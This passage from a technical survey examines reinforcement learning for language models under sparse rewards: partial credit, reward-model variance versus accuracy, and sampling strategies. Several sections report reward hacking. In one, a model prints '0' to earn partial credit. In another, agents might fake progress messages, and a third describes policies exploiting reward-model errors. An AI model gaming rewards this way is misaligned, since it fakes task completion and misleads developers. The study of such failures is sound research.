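| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, partial credit sped up learning at first, but the advantage later disappeared. Success within 16 attempts was lower with partial credit in all four comparisons, although a single difference of two points means little with 403 problems. Partial credit also did not make a new set of problems solvable. In the first comparison, the two rewards led to different outcomes on only 97 of the training problems, with 52 solved under one reward alone and 45 under the other.

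The scores were varied enough to learn from. Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained three or more distinct values. To test whether the updates moved the model toward correct programs, Li and colleagues selected 392 problems for which an early version of the model had produced no correct program in its group. For each problem, they took a correct program from a stronger model, applied one small update based on the partial scores and measured whether that program became more likely. On the whole, its probability barely changed. The same kind of update clearly made the correct program more likely when they added a reworded version of it to the group.

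They then used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to sort the wrong programs into those that needed only a small fix and those that took an unpromising approach. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of these, an unpromising program scored higher than every fixable one. In 225 of the 392 groups, at least one unpromising program had a positive advantage while a fixable one had a negative advantage.

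One of their examples asks for a program that computes, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that divided enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to a proper solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the update favoured the brute-force approach, even though it could not be repaired.

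This evidence is limited because a language model assigned the labels and each problem had only one reference program, although a correct program can take many forms. But it fits the theory that partial credit helps if high-scoring failures resemble correct programs. The number of tests passed doesn't reliably measure that resemblance.

Weighting the tests might make the score more informative. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that simple test counts mislead training, a problem it calls cardinality bias. If nine of ten tests are easy, a program can earn 0.9 without passing the difficult one. The paper proposes giving harder tests more weight. Li and colleagues tried a different weighting by difficulty in their first setting and saw no benefit. The model solved 40.4% of test problems in one attempt and 55.3% in 16.

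### Partial credit as a warm-up

Partial credit has a clearer benefit when a model never succeeds at all. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles adapted from the game Manufactoria. The model had to write programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, in a language the researchers had made up. In the main set of puzzles, it failed every puzzle even with 128 attempts. They compared three ways of training it:

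- With an all-or-nothing reward, training stagnated.
- With the share of tests passed, the average score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
- With the share of tests passed as a warm-up and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The warm-up made success common enough for sampling to find it, though it didn't teach the model to solve the puzzles. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 programs each. If the warm-up raised the success rate to 0.1%, for example, about half of these steps would contain at least one correct program.

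This recipe doesn't always work. On a harder set of puzzles called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, but no program passed every test, so an all-or-nothing reward had no successes to reinforce.

Li and colleagues also tried a warm-up, with partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps. Their model ended at 40.6% in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, almost the same as with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. The warm-up probably made little difference because the model found enough correct programs with the all-or-nothing reward alone to end up solving about three quarters of the training problems. Sun and colleagues reported faster and smoother learning from a brief warm-up when the starting success rate was small but not zero, so a warm-up may still save time in such cases.

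### When the easiest points require no solution

Some schemes also give credit for signs of progress, such as running without an error. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems in Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for a program that ran but gave a wrong output. The model often labeled its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". The reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions, and the resulting models scored lower on two sets of problems than a comparison model from the same project.

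Printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds 1% of the time, crashes 20% of the time and otherwise runs with a wrong output. It earns 0.01 + 0.79 × 0.2 = 0.168 on average, which is less than printing "0" earns. In general, a serious attempt earns more only if its success rate is more than a quarter of its crash rate, which is least likely on hard problems.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes even more credit for these early stages. A program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, which leaves only 0.4 for passing the tests. A program that prints a fixed string would therefore earn more than half the maximum reward.

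Developers can make such credit harder to fake. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives −10 to a program that fails completely and adds 0.1 for each completed stage, such as loading the data or training a model. A separate copy of the language model inserts commands that print a message when the program completes a stage, because the model in training could otherwise learn to print these messages without doing the work.

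### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and the usual reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. Partial credit is easier to justify for rubrics than for programs, because medical advice that satisfies most items can be useful, while a program that fails one test may be worthless. With a long rubric, an all-or-nothing reward would also be zero for almost every answer.

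But a model can still raise its average reward through easy items while failing hard ones. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, warn that it can do so by becoming more complete while remaining inaccurate. They sorted rubric items into five classes, including accuracy and completeness, and rewarded one class at a time instead of the average, which also varies less between answers. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health-related prompts with rubrics from experts, final scores rose by 0.011 to 0.026 across four model sizes, including from 0.556 to 0.576 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.762 to 0.788 for Qwen3-14B.

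These gains are small, and their reliability is hard to judge because the paper's figures for the variation between runs contradict one another. Both methods give partial credit, so the experiment compares two ways of distributing it and doesn't test whether partial credit is better than none.

### Does the model already succeed sometimes?

Suppose correct answers earn 1, partly correct answers earn r and all others earn 0. Write p for the probability of a correct answer and m for the probability of a partly correct one. The expected reward is p + rm, so the advantage of a partly correct answer is

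r − (p + rm) = r(1 − m) − p

The update reinforces partly correct answers as long as p is below r(1 − m). With r = 0.5 and m = 0.6, this continues until the model succeeds 20% of the time.

Partial credit is most useful when the model almost never samples a full success, because partly correct answers are the only ones worth reinforcing. It is riskiest when full success is rare but reachable and partial success is common. For example, at a success probability of p = 0.05, about a third of groups of eight samples contain a correct answer, but partial credit still pulls the policy towards incomplete ones. If the model samples neither full nor partial successes, partial credit has nothing to reward.

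A smaller r reduces the risk. With r = 0.05, the update stops reinforcing partly correct answers once p reaches 2%. This helps less with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards in a group without a success. If the eight programs at the start of this section earned a tenth of their partial credit, their advantages would not change.

The scale of partial credit does matter when a program in the group succeeds. If the best of the eight programs passed all ten tests, full partial credit would give the two programs that passed four tests an advantage of +0.40 each. With a tenth of that credit, their advantage would be −0.31, while the correct program's advantage would rise from 2.30 to 2.64. Small partial credit therefore still guides the model when every program fails, but mainly reinforces full success once a program achieves it.

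## What makes a learned reward model give a useful gradient?

A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so a group of failed answers still produces an update. But if every answer the policy is likely to write gets nearly the same score, the exact gradient is close to zero, much as it is with a checker that almost always returns zero. A useful reward model has to rank answers roughly correctly, which is all that developers usually test, and also spread out the scores of the answers the current policy writes.

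### Text generators trained against a discriminator

Several groups ran into this problem in the late 2010s, before reward models for chatbots became common, when they trained text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs). In these GANs, a generator writes text and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a text comes from a collection of real texts. The generator's reward rises with D, and the researchers keep retraining the discriminator on the generator's latest output. Early in training, the generator's text is nearly random and easy to tell from real text, so D is close to zero for almost every sample.

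Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, gave each token its own reward by having the generator finish the text several times from that token and averaging the discriminator's score, D, over the completions. They describe neither a baseline nor large batches. Averaging doesn't help if D is close to zero for every completion, so they first trained the generator with supervision until it stopped improving. When they cut this phase to 20 passes through the data, the later training was slow and unstable. They attribute this to a near-random generator getting almost the same low reward whatever it does.

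After the full supervised phase, training against the discriminator did help. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged SeqGAN's poems to be human-written 54% of the time, compared with 42% for poems from supervised training alone and 60% for real poems.

*ReGAN* (Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues, 2018) compared REINFORCE with two estimators designed to have lower variance, using one reward for the whole text. The toy task was to alternate the symbol x with one of four arithmetic operators. None of the estimators, including the lower-variance ones, learned anything without supervised pretraining. One pretraining pass through the data was enough for sequences of three symbols, and the paper used three passes for sequences of 15. A generator that picks symbols at random gets a sequence of three right about 3% of the time, but a sequence of 15 only about once in two million tries.

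*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) made the task easier by having the generator fill gaps in real texts. The discriminator judged each new token separately, so one odd word did not give the whole sentence a low score. Each token's reward was log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the token is real. Fedus and colleagues used a critic as the baseline, which they found reduced the variance of the gradient estimates about tenfold. They also started from a supervised model.

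In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a text GAN, ScratchGAN, without supervised pretraining. Its discriminator judged the text after every token, and each token received a reward of 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's output. They used large batches of 512 or 768 texts. Their baseline was a moving average of past rewards, which helped on some datasets. They also discounted later rewards so heavily that, in their best setting for news sentences, a reward three tokens later counted for only about 1% of its full value.

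"Training Language GANs from Scratch" tested its method by adding the parts one by one, and larger batches brought the biggest improvement. The starting system already had a reward for every token, so this test doesn't show how much those rewards contributed. The final model was about as good as a supervised model on some measures of quality and diversity, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, was much worse, at 154 compared with 42.

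Work on GANs for text is now mainly of historical interest. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, called their benefits rather unclear, and developers now start reinforcement learning from pretrained models that already write fluently. The survey also describes a variant that compared generated texts in pairs, instead of comparing them with real ones, and reward models for chatbots also learn from pairs.

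### From preference pairs to scores

To turn comparisons between two answers to the same prompt into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y1) − r(y2))))

Here r is the reward model's score. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that scores 1 higher than the other is preferred with probability 73%, and one that scores 3 higher with probability 95%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on score differences. This is harmless, since RLOO and GRPO also use only differences.

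Developers mostly evaluate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. A pair counts as correct whether the scores differ by 0.001 or 5, so accuracy does not measure the distance between scores, which the gradient depends on.

The training loss depends on the difference between two answers' rewards, but that difference partly reflects how much people agree. If 90% of annotators prefer the first answer, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 60% do, it is about 0.4, and if they split evenly, it is 0. An even split can mean that the two answers are equally good or that people disagree strongly about them.

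Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to represent this disagreement separately. Their reward model gives each answer an average score and a standard deviation. The standard deviation expresses uncertainty about the answer's value, which is different from reward variance. Preferences alone cannot determine both numbers, because doubling all the averages and standard deviations leaves every preference probability unchanged.

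Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels per answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 16%. If its quality is normally distributed, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are instead 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. They report better reward models and better policies on four datasets where annotators often disagreed. The extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the method also had more information than preferences alone provide.

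### Perfect ranking with almost no gradient

Suppose a policy can write four kinds of answer, each with its own logit. Two reward models, both using the full range from 0 to 1, score them as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

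Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong. But most of A's reward range separates gibberish from everything else, and this policy never writes gibberish. The reward variance is about 0.00003 under A and 0.01 under B. The logit of the excellent answer grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.00015 under A and 0.0098 under B. Training therefore starts about 65 times as fast with B, the less accurate model.

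Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this can happen in general. Their first theorem covers any language model that uses softmax and assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It gives a minimum time for the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, whether one measures the reward model's score or the true reward:

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

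The average is over the training prompts before training begins. The proof extends the 2023 gradient bound, which shows only that the gradient starts out small. Razin and colleagues show that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The formula gives a weak lower limit. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10, but the actual time in the toy policy with one right answer rises by a factor of about 1,000.

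The second theorem compares reward models when every answer has its own logit. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes the true reward rise much faster, because it scores one good answer far above everything else. The guaranteed time is still proportional to 1 divided by that answer's starting probability, so a rare answer can take long to learn. The theorem only shows that such reward models exist, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not bad for training in general.

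A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose A and B are now two excellent answers. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else 0, and a second gives B a score of 1 and everything else 0. A policy that writes A 30% of the time and B once in 10,000 tries has a reward variance of 0.21 with the first reward model and 0.0001 with the second. For a policy with these two probabilities swapped, the second reward model is the useful one. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score for all policies cannot show which one is best for a particular policy.

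### Training Pythia-2.8B with different reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training the language model Pythia-2.8B with RLOO. Because human ratings are expensive, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the "true" reward. They trained five other reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. These five differed in how many of their training prompts had answer pairs written by the policy. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers.

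A sixth reward model kept the order of ArmoRM's scores but compressed the differences between them, which made it perfectly accurate with low reward variance. All scores were put on a common scale so that the variances could be compared.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
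| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training with the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. The next table shows how properties of the reward models correlated with progress after one pass.

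| Property | Correlation with gain in the score used for training | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of reward variance and overall accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

These correlations appear to rest on only six reward models, including the compressed one, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. That model lowers the correlations for accuracy, and they note that accuracy need not correlate negatively with progress in other collections of reward models. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so they cannot be used to tell which of the two matters. The evidence that accuracy alone is not enough comes from the compressed model.

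The early advantage did not last with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner when training on the learned reward models than when training on the true reward itself, and it sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy finds texts that the reward model scores highly but that are not good. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to change less in reaching a given level of true reward.

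In a second experiment, several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models were trained with four public reward models. The best reward model depended on the language model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. High reward variance makes the policy change quickly, whether or not the change is an improvement.

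### Counting only the harmful mistakes

Shang and colleagues tried to improve ranking accuracy by ignoring mistakes that should do little harm. An answer that scores below the policy's average has a negative advantage, so the update normally makes it less likely. If a reward model gives a bad answer 0.3 and a better one 0.2, the ranking is wrong, but when the policy's average score is 0.5, neither answer gains. Their harm-aware accuracy therefore counts a comparison as correct if

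highest score among the rejected answers < max(score of the preferred answer, average score of the policy)

If the rejected answer scored 0.7 and the preferred one 0.6, the comparison would count as wrong, because the update would favour the worse answer. Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy's average score, which is estimated from samples, so the same reward model can have different accuracies for different policies.

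This measure can overlook a serious mistake. If the preferred answer is a rare correct solution and the reward model scores it below average, training will make that solution less likely. The measure still counts the comparison as correct as long as the rejected answers also score below average. Shang and colleagues acknowledge in their theory that a low score usually does no harm unless the answer is among the best possible.

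They also prove that mistakes on very unlikely answers have little effect for a limited time compared with training on the true reward, which would itself learn slowly from such rare answers. The misjudged answers must be extremely rare for this guarantee to hold. In one simple case, with feature vectors of length 1, a training time of 1 and rewards that are wrong by at most 1, their combined probability must be below about one in a million to guarantee that the resulting policies stay within 1% of each other.

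To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also typically lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to comparisons between likely answers did not consistently help.

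But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the results for any single language model are weak evidence. Shang and colleagues call reliable evaluation of reward models an open problem. For now, a short training run with the intended policy is probably a better test than any accuracy score.

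### Pairs from the current policy

Developers can increase reward variance by training the reward model on answers from the policy it will score. In the Pythia experiment, going from no pairs of these answers to pairs for every prompt doubled the variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, and raised accuracy on the policy's own answers from 0.587 to 0.660. Training on these pairs forces the reward model to learn the differences that occur between the policy's answers.

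When the reward model was trained only on the policy's own answers, its accuracy on UltraFeedback answers fell to 0.630, compared with 0.732 when a quarter of the prompts kept their original pairs. The variance hardly differed. The mixed version seems safer because the policy's answers change during training, so the reward model will have to judge unfamiliar ones.

Developers can also collect new pairs and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. GANs do this automatically with the discriminator. Yu and colleagues found that the discriminator's signal gradually became misleading when they updated the generator many times before retraining the discriminator. Retraining it more often made learning stable.

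If the policy never writes a correct answer to a hard problem, every fresh pair consists of two failures. The reward model can learn from these pairs which failures people prefer, but learning what a correct answer looks like requires other data.

### Normalising and bounding the scores

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the reward variance by c², so the variances of two reward models are comparable only when their scores are on the same scale. Like increasing the reward for success, uniform scaling doesn't make the gradient estimates more reliable.

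GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which corrects for a reward model that shrinks all score differences by the same factor. But if a group's scores all lie between 0.300 and 0.307 and differ mostly because of the reward model's errors, the division gives those errors as much weight as real differences in quality.

Applying a bounded function to the scores limits how far one extreme score can dominate a group. A common choice is the sigmoid, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. A centred sigmoid stretches this range to −1 to 1. ScratchGAN's reward, 2D − 1, is a centred sigmoid of the discriminator's raw output, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues report that bounded rewards helped stabilize training. The table compares this reward with MaskGAN's log D.

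| Raw output | D | 2D − 1 | log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.2 | 0.0001 | −0.9998 | −9.2 |
| −4.6 | 0.01 | −0.98 | −4.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | −0.0001 |

The centred sigmoid separates texts with scores near its centre but gives all very bad texts almost the same reward, which is a problem if the policy still writes only bad texts. Its centre should therefore be near the scores that the policy currently receives. Raw scores of −6, −5 and −4 become −0.995, −0.987 and −0.964 if the centre is at 0, but −0.46, 0 and 0.46 if it is at −5. The logarithm keeps very bad texts apart, but it has no lower limit, so one terrible token can dominate an update.

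Suppose a policy has found a text that the reward model wrongly scores at 10, while the other seven answers in the group get reasonable scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. GRPO gives the flawed text an advantage of 2.63 and the two answers that scored 1 an advantage of −0.22 each, so the update makes those two good answers less likely. If the scores first pass through a sigmoid centred at 0.5, the advantages of those two answers become +0.32, while the flawed text still gets +2.34. Bounding the reward therefore lets the update favour the best of the other answers, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the reward model's mistake.

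### Averaging over reward models and rubric items

Combining several reward models in an ensemble can make such mistakes harder to exploit, because a text has to get a mistakenly high score from several models at once. Razin and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that an ensemble is also less likely to give all probable answers nearly equal scores. If one reward model has a variance of 0.4 on a prompt and another gives every answer the same score, their average still has a variance of 0.1. The policy gets some signal, although less than from the first model alone.

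Averaging generally reduces variance unless the scores rise and fall together. Lan and colleagues prove this for their classes of rubric items. Suppose each class has the same reward variance σ² and the correlation between any two is at most ρ. With class weights β1, β2 and so on that add up to 1, the variance of the average is at most

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ βm²)

If the scores for five equally weighted classes each have variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, their average has variance 0.6 × σ². In an experiment on HealthBench, Qwen3-4B generated 16 answers per prompt and a larger model judged them. The variance was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate classes but only 0.10 for the average.

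Lan and colleagues suggest this partly explains the small gains they got from rewarding one class at a time. But they trained with GRPO, which cancels any uniform loss of spread. The gains may have come instead from concentrating on one kind of improvement at a time.

Averaging rubric items can also make groups with no signal rarer. Suppose a rubric has five independent items, and each answer satisfies each item 10% of the time. If the reward depends on a single item, all eight answers in a group score zero 43% of the time. If the reward is the average of all five items, this happens in only 1.5% of groups. Averaging cuts the reward variance to a fifth, yet far more groups produce an update. The mean reward variance over many prompts can therefore be misleading, and developers should also check how many groups have no spread in reward.

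### How much spread is worth how much error?

A simple case combines spread and accuracy in one formula. Suppose every answer has its own logit and training follows the natural policy gradient, so that each answer's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its advantage. The expected true reward then changes at a speed equal to the covariance between the reward model's score and the true reward:

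speed = correlation × (standard deviation of the score) × (standard deviation of the true reward)

All three quantities refer to answers from the current policy. In the Pythia experiment, the compressed reward model had a standard deviation of 0.33, and the highest-variance model had one of 0.79. Even if the compressed model's scores correlated perfectly with the true reward, the highest-variance model would need a correlation of only 0.42 to match the compressed model's speed. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment used a different update and a network with shared parameters, but it fits the finding that variance and accuracy together predicted progress best.

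Variance in the reward model's scores is useful only if the scores correlate with the true reward. Assigning each text a fixed random score would produce plenty of variance, but the policy would learn to write whichever texts happened to score well. The correlation also changes during training. As the policy moves towards high-scoring texts, it produces more of those that the reward model overrates, and once the correlation becomes negative, the true reward falls. High variance speeds up both the early gains and the later exploitation of the reward model's errors. Developers therefore often stop after a few passes through the data, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model can slow the decline.

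When success is rare, the last factor in the formula is also small. It is only about 0.1 when the true reward is 0 or 1 and the success probability is 1%. A reward model can still move the policy towards failures that resemble correct answers, as partial credit can. Its scores for failed answers then matter most, but a benchmark that compares good answers with bad ones may not test them.

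## What works when every sample fails?

Sampling more answers helps only if the model occasionally solves the problem. When it practically never does, most changes to the algorithm won't help either. The methods that have worked in that case add information from outside the model's own failed attempts, such as easier problems, part of a solution or a written critique.

The success rate below which a model will probably never solve a problem during training depends on the compute available. In a typical run by Li and colleagues, the model wrote about two million answers to 17,917 problems, or roughly 114 per problem. If each answer to a problem has a fixed 1% chance of being correct, the model has a 68% chance of solving that problem at least once in such a run. At 0.01% per answer, the chance is about 1%.

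### Discarding groups with equal rewards

The simplest way to handle a group whose answers all earn the same reward is to drop it. The training method DAPO does this, then samples more prompts until the batch has enough groups with differing rewards. Reinforce-Rej, from "A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning", drops the same groups but uses plain REINFORCE.

Under GRPO, the dropped groups contribute nothing to the reward gradient, so dropping them only saves computation in the update. Refilling the batch makes each step less noisy but requires sampling many more answers. At p = 0.01 with groups of eight, 7.7% of groups are mixed, so filling a batch with 128 mixed groups requires about 1,660 groups, or more than 13,000 answers. Dropping matters more under plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for wrong answers, because all-wrong groups can then harm the policy.

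Xiong and colleagues, who developed Reinforce-Ada, object that DAPO biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. GRPO has much the same bias, because in both methods a hard prompt contributes to training only when its group happens to contain a success.

Removing prompts before training starts does more lasting harm, because the model can't practise on them later, when they might have become easier. For their own experiments, Xiong and colleagues excluded problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

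Other methods change which prompts the model sees or how it samples answers. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes storing and reusing prompts that gave a useful mix of right and wrong answers. This led to far fewer equal-reward groups and sped up early learning, but accuracy eventually converged with that of ordinary training. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes adjusting each prompt's sampling temperature based on its history, and reports better results on several mathematics tests. This can help only if a different temperature makes a correct answer likely enough to appear.

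### Sampling until a success appears

Reinforce-Ada draws more samples for hard prompts instead of dropping them. Xiong and colleagues argue that many groups of samples earn zero reward because they are too small. On part of their problem collection, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was correct in 26.5% of single attempts but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

One version of Reinforce-Ada samples answers in rounds. It stops sampling for a prompt once it has enough correct answers, or enough of both correct and wrong ones, or has reached a limit of 32. It then picks four answers for the update, half of them correct if possible, and uses the success rate among all sampled answers as the baseline. Another version estimates each prompt's success probability p from earlier training and makes the number of samples proportional to 1/√p.

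The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 600 steps. Accuracy is a weighted average over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 answers | 45.3 | 102 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | 46.1 | – |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 47.3 | – |
| DAPO | 45.9 | – |
| Reinforce-Ada, until enough correct answers | 46.1 | 228 |
| Reinforce-Ada, until enough correct and wrong answers | 47.6 | 290 |
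| Reinforce-Ada, estimated success probability | 46.5 | 128 |

The best version generated roughly eight to ten answers per prompt and did about as well as GRPO with 16. But each step took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with four answers, so the 2.3-point gain over that baseline comes partly from extra compute. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the same version raised accuracy from 53.3% to 54.6% and took 1.6 times as long per step.

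Some of the extra sampling was needed to find wrong answers rather than rare correct ones. After about 300 steps, the best version began to need more samples again because the model now solved many prompts so reliably that wrong answers had become rare.

Choosing answers by their reward also changes the objective. With two correct and two wrong answers, a prompt at p = 0.01 looks as if the model solves it half the time, and the average update is about 50 times the true gradient. Hard prompts then get roughly the same relative weight as they would if the objective were log p, which is what Xiong and colleagues want. Their formula for this version includes a further factor of 1/p, which would favour hard prompts even more.

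Stopping early can also distort the estimate of p. If sampling stops at the first success and p is estimated as 1 divided by the number of answers sampled, the estimate averages 0.047 for a prompt with p = 0.01. Waiting for more successes reduces this error.

### Moving a fixed budget to harder prompts

Li and colleagues keep the total number of answers fixed and divide it unevenly. They treat this as a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable items that fit into a limited space. Giving N answers to a prompt with success probability p has the value

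(1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N) × p(1 − p)²

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. The second approximates how much one update would raise p and is largest at p = 1/3. The algorithm takes p from the previous pass through the data and finds the best division in a second or two.

Suppose two prompts have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Sampling eight answers for each produces an average of 1.56 mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures. Sampling five for the easier prompt and eleven for the harder one raises the average to 1.62. The second factor makes the harder prompt somewhat less valuable, but there is still a reason to sample more answers for it.

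The case for extra answers is weak at p = 0.01, where a third answer has less value under the formula than an eleventh answer to the prompt at p = 0.5. For a prompt that the model has never solved, the estimated p and the value are both zero, so Li and colleagues give such prompts whatever budget is left over. These prompts receive leftover budget mostly late in training, when many other prompts have become easy.

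The method gave some prompts as many as 93 answers while keeping the average at eight. It raised the share of answers that contributed to the gradient by about 20% to 40%. For three of the four models tested, average accuracy was 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than with GRPO. For the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Li and colleagues report a gain of 2.7 points, but their scores on the individual tests imply only about half a point. With an average of four answers per prompt, the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was larger, from 39.8% to 45.5%.

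Reallocating samples helped less on the hardest problems. After 1,000 steps with reallocation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still failed every attempt at 3,596 problems, compared with 3,793 after ordinary GRPO. It had solved 577 of the 3,596 at least once during training, but had apparently never solved the other 3,019, about 17% of the collection, so reallocating samples gave it nothing to learn from on those problems.

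### Learning from groups with equal rewards

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Prompt Left Behind* that groups with equal rewards can still be useful. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards the answers in an all-correct group and penalizes those in an all-wrong one. Each token's weight depends on the entropy of the model's probabilities at that position, which is high where several tokens were plausible. For mixed groups, the method is identical to GRPO, according to the paper's project page (2026).

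When every answer in a group is wrong, the checker doesn't show which tokens were mistakes, and neither do the entropies, which come from the policy. If the model never succeeds and each token's weight depends only on the text before it, the average update is exactly zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The entropy at a token's position meets this condition because it is fixed before the model samples the token.

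A weight that also depends on later tokens can make the average gradient non-zero, but the gradient's direction then reflects the policy's uncertainty, not the solution to the problem. If success is rare but possible, penalizing failures gives a very weak signal towards success and may also help by keeping the model's answers varied.

Le and colleagues report that their method, RL-ZVP, gains up to 8.61 percentage points over GRPO on mathematics tests. The method also learns from all-correct groups, so the gains may not come from failures. In a later comparison, *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that adding RL-ZVP to its version of GRPO improved scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points for two small Qwen3.5 models tested on text, images and video.

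*Beyond Entropy* (2026) criticizes RL-ZVP because high entropy may accompany a confused step as easily as a useful one. Its own method tries to estimate whether each token is correct, and it averaged 3.2 points more than RL-ZVP in a test that trained only on equal-reward groups. Both comparisons come from teams with competing methods, so neither is neutral.

### What zeros cannot tell an algorithm

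Suppose a model never writes 17 or 23 in its sampled answers to a problem. Every sample earns zero whether the correct answer is 17 or 23. An algorithm that uses only these samples and their rewards would make the same update in both cases, so it can't systematically favour the right answer. This holds for any baseline, any scaling of the reward and any way of dividing the zeros among the tokens.

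When success is rare but possible, the rewards contain some information, but very little per answer. A reward that is 1 with probability 0.001 provides about 0.011 bits on average, compared with 1 bit at a probability of one half.

The model can still improve on an unsolved problem if it learns something relevant elsewhere. A prover, a teacher's solution or success on related problems can provide information that distinguishes 17 from 23, which all-zero rewards don't provide. However, using that information turned out to be difficult even on a simple puzzle.

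### Four methods on a graph puzzle

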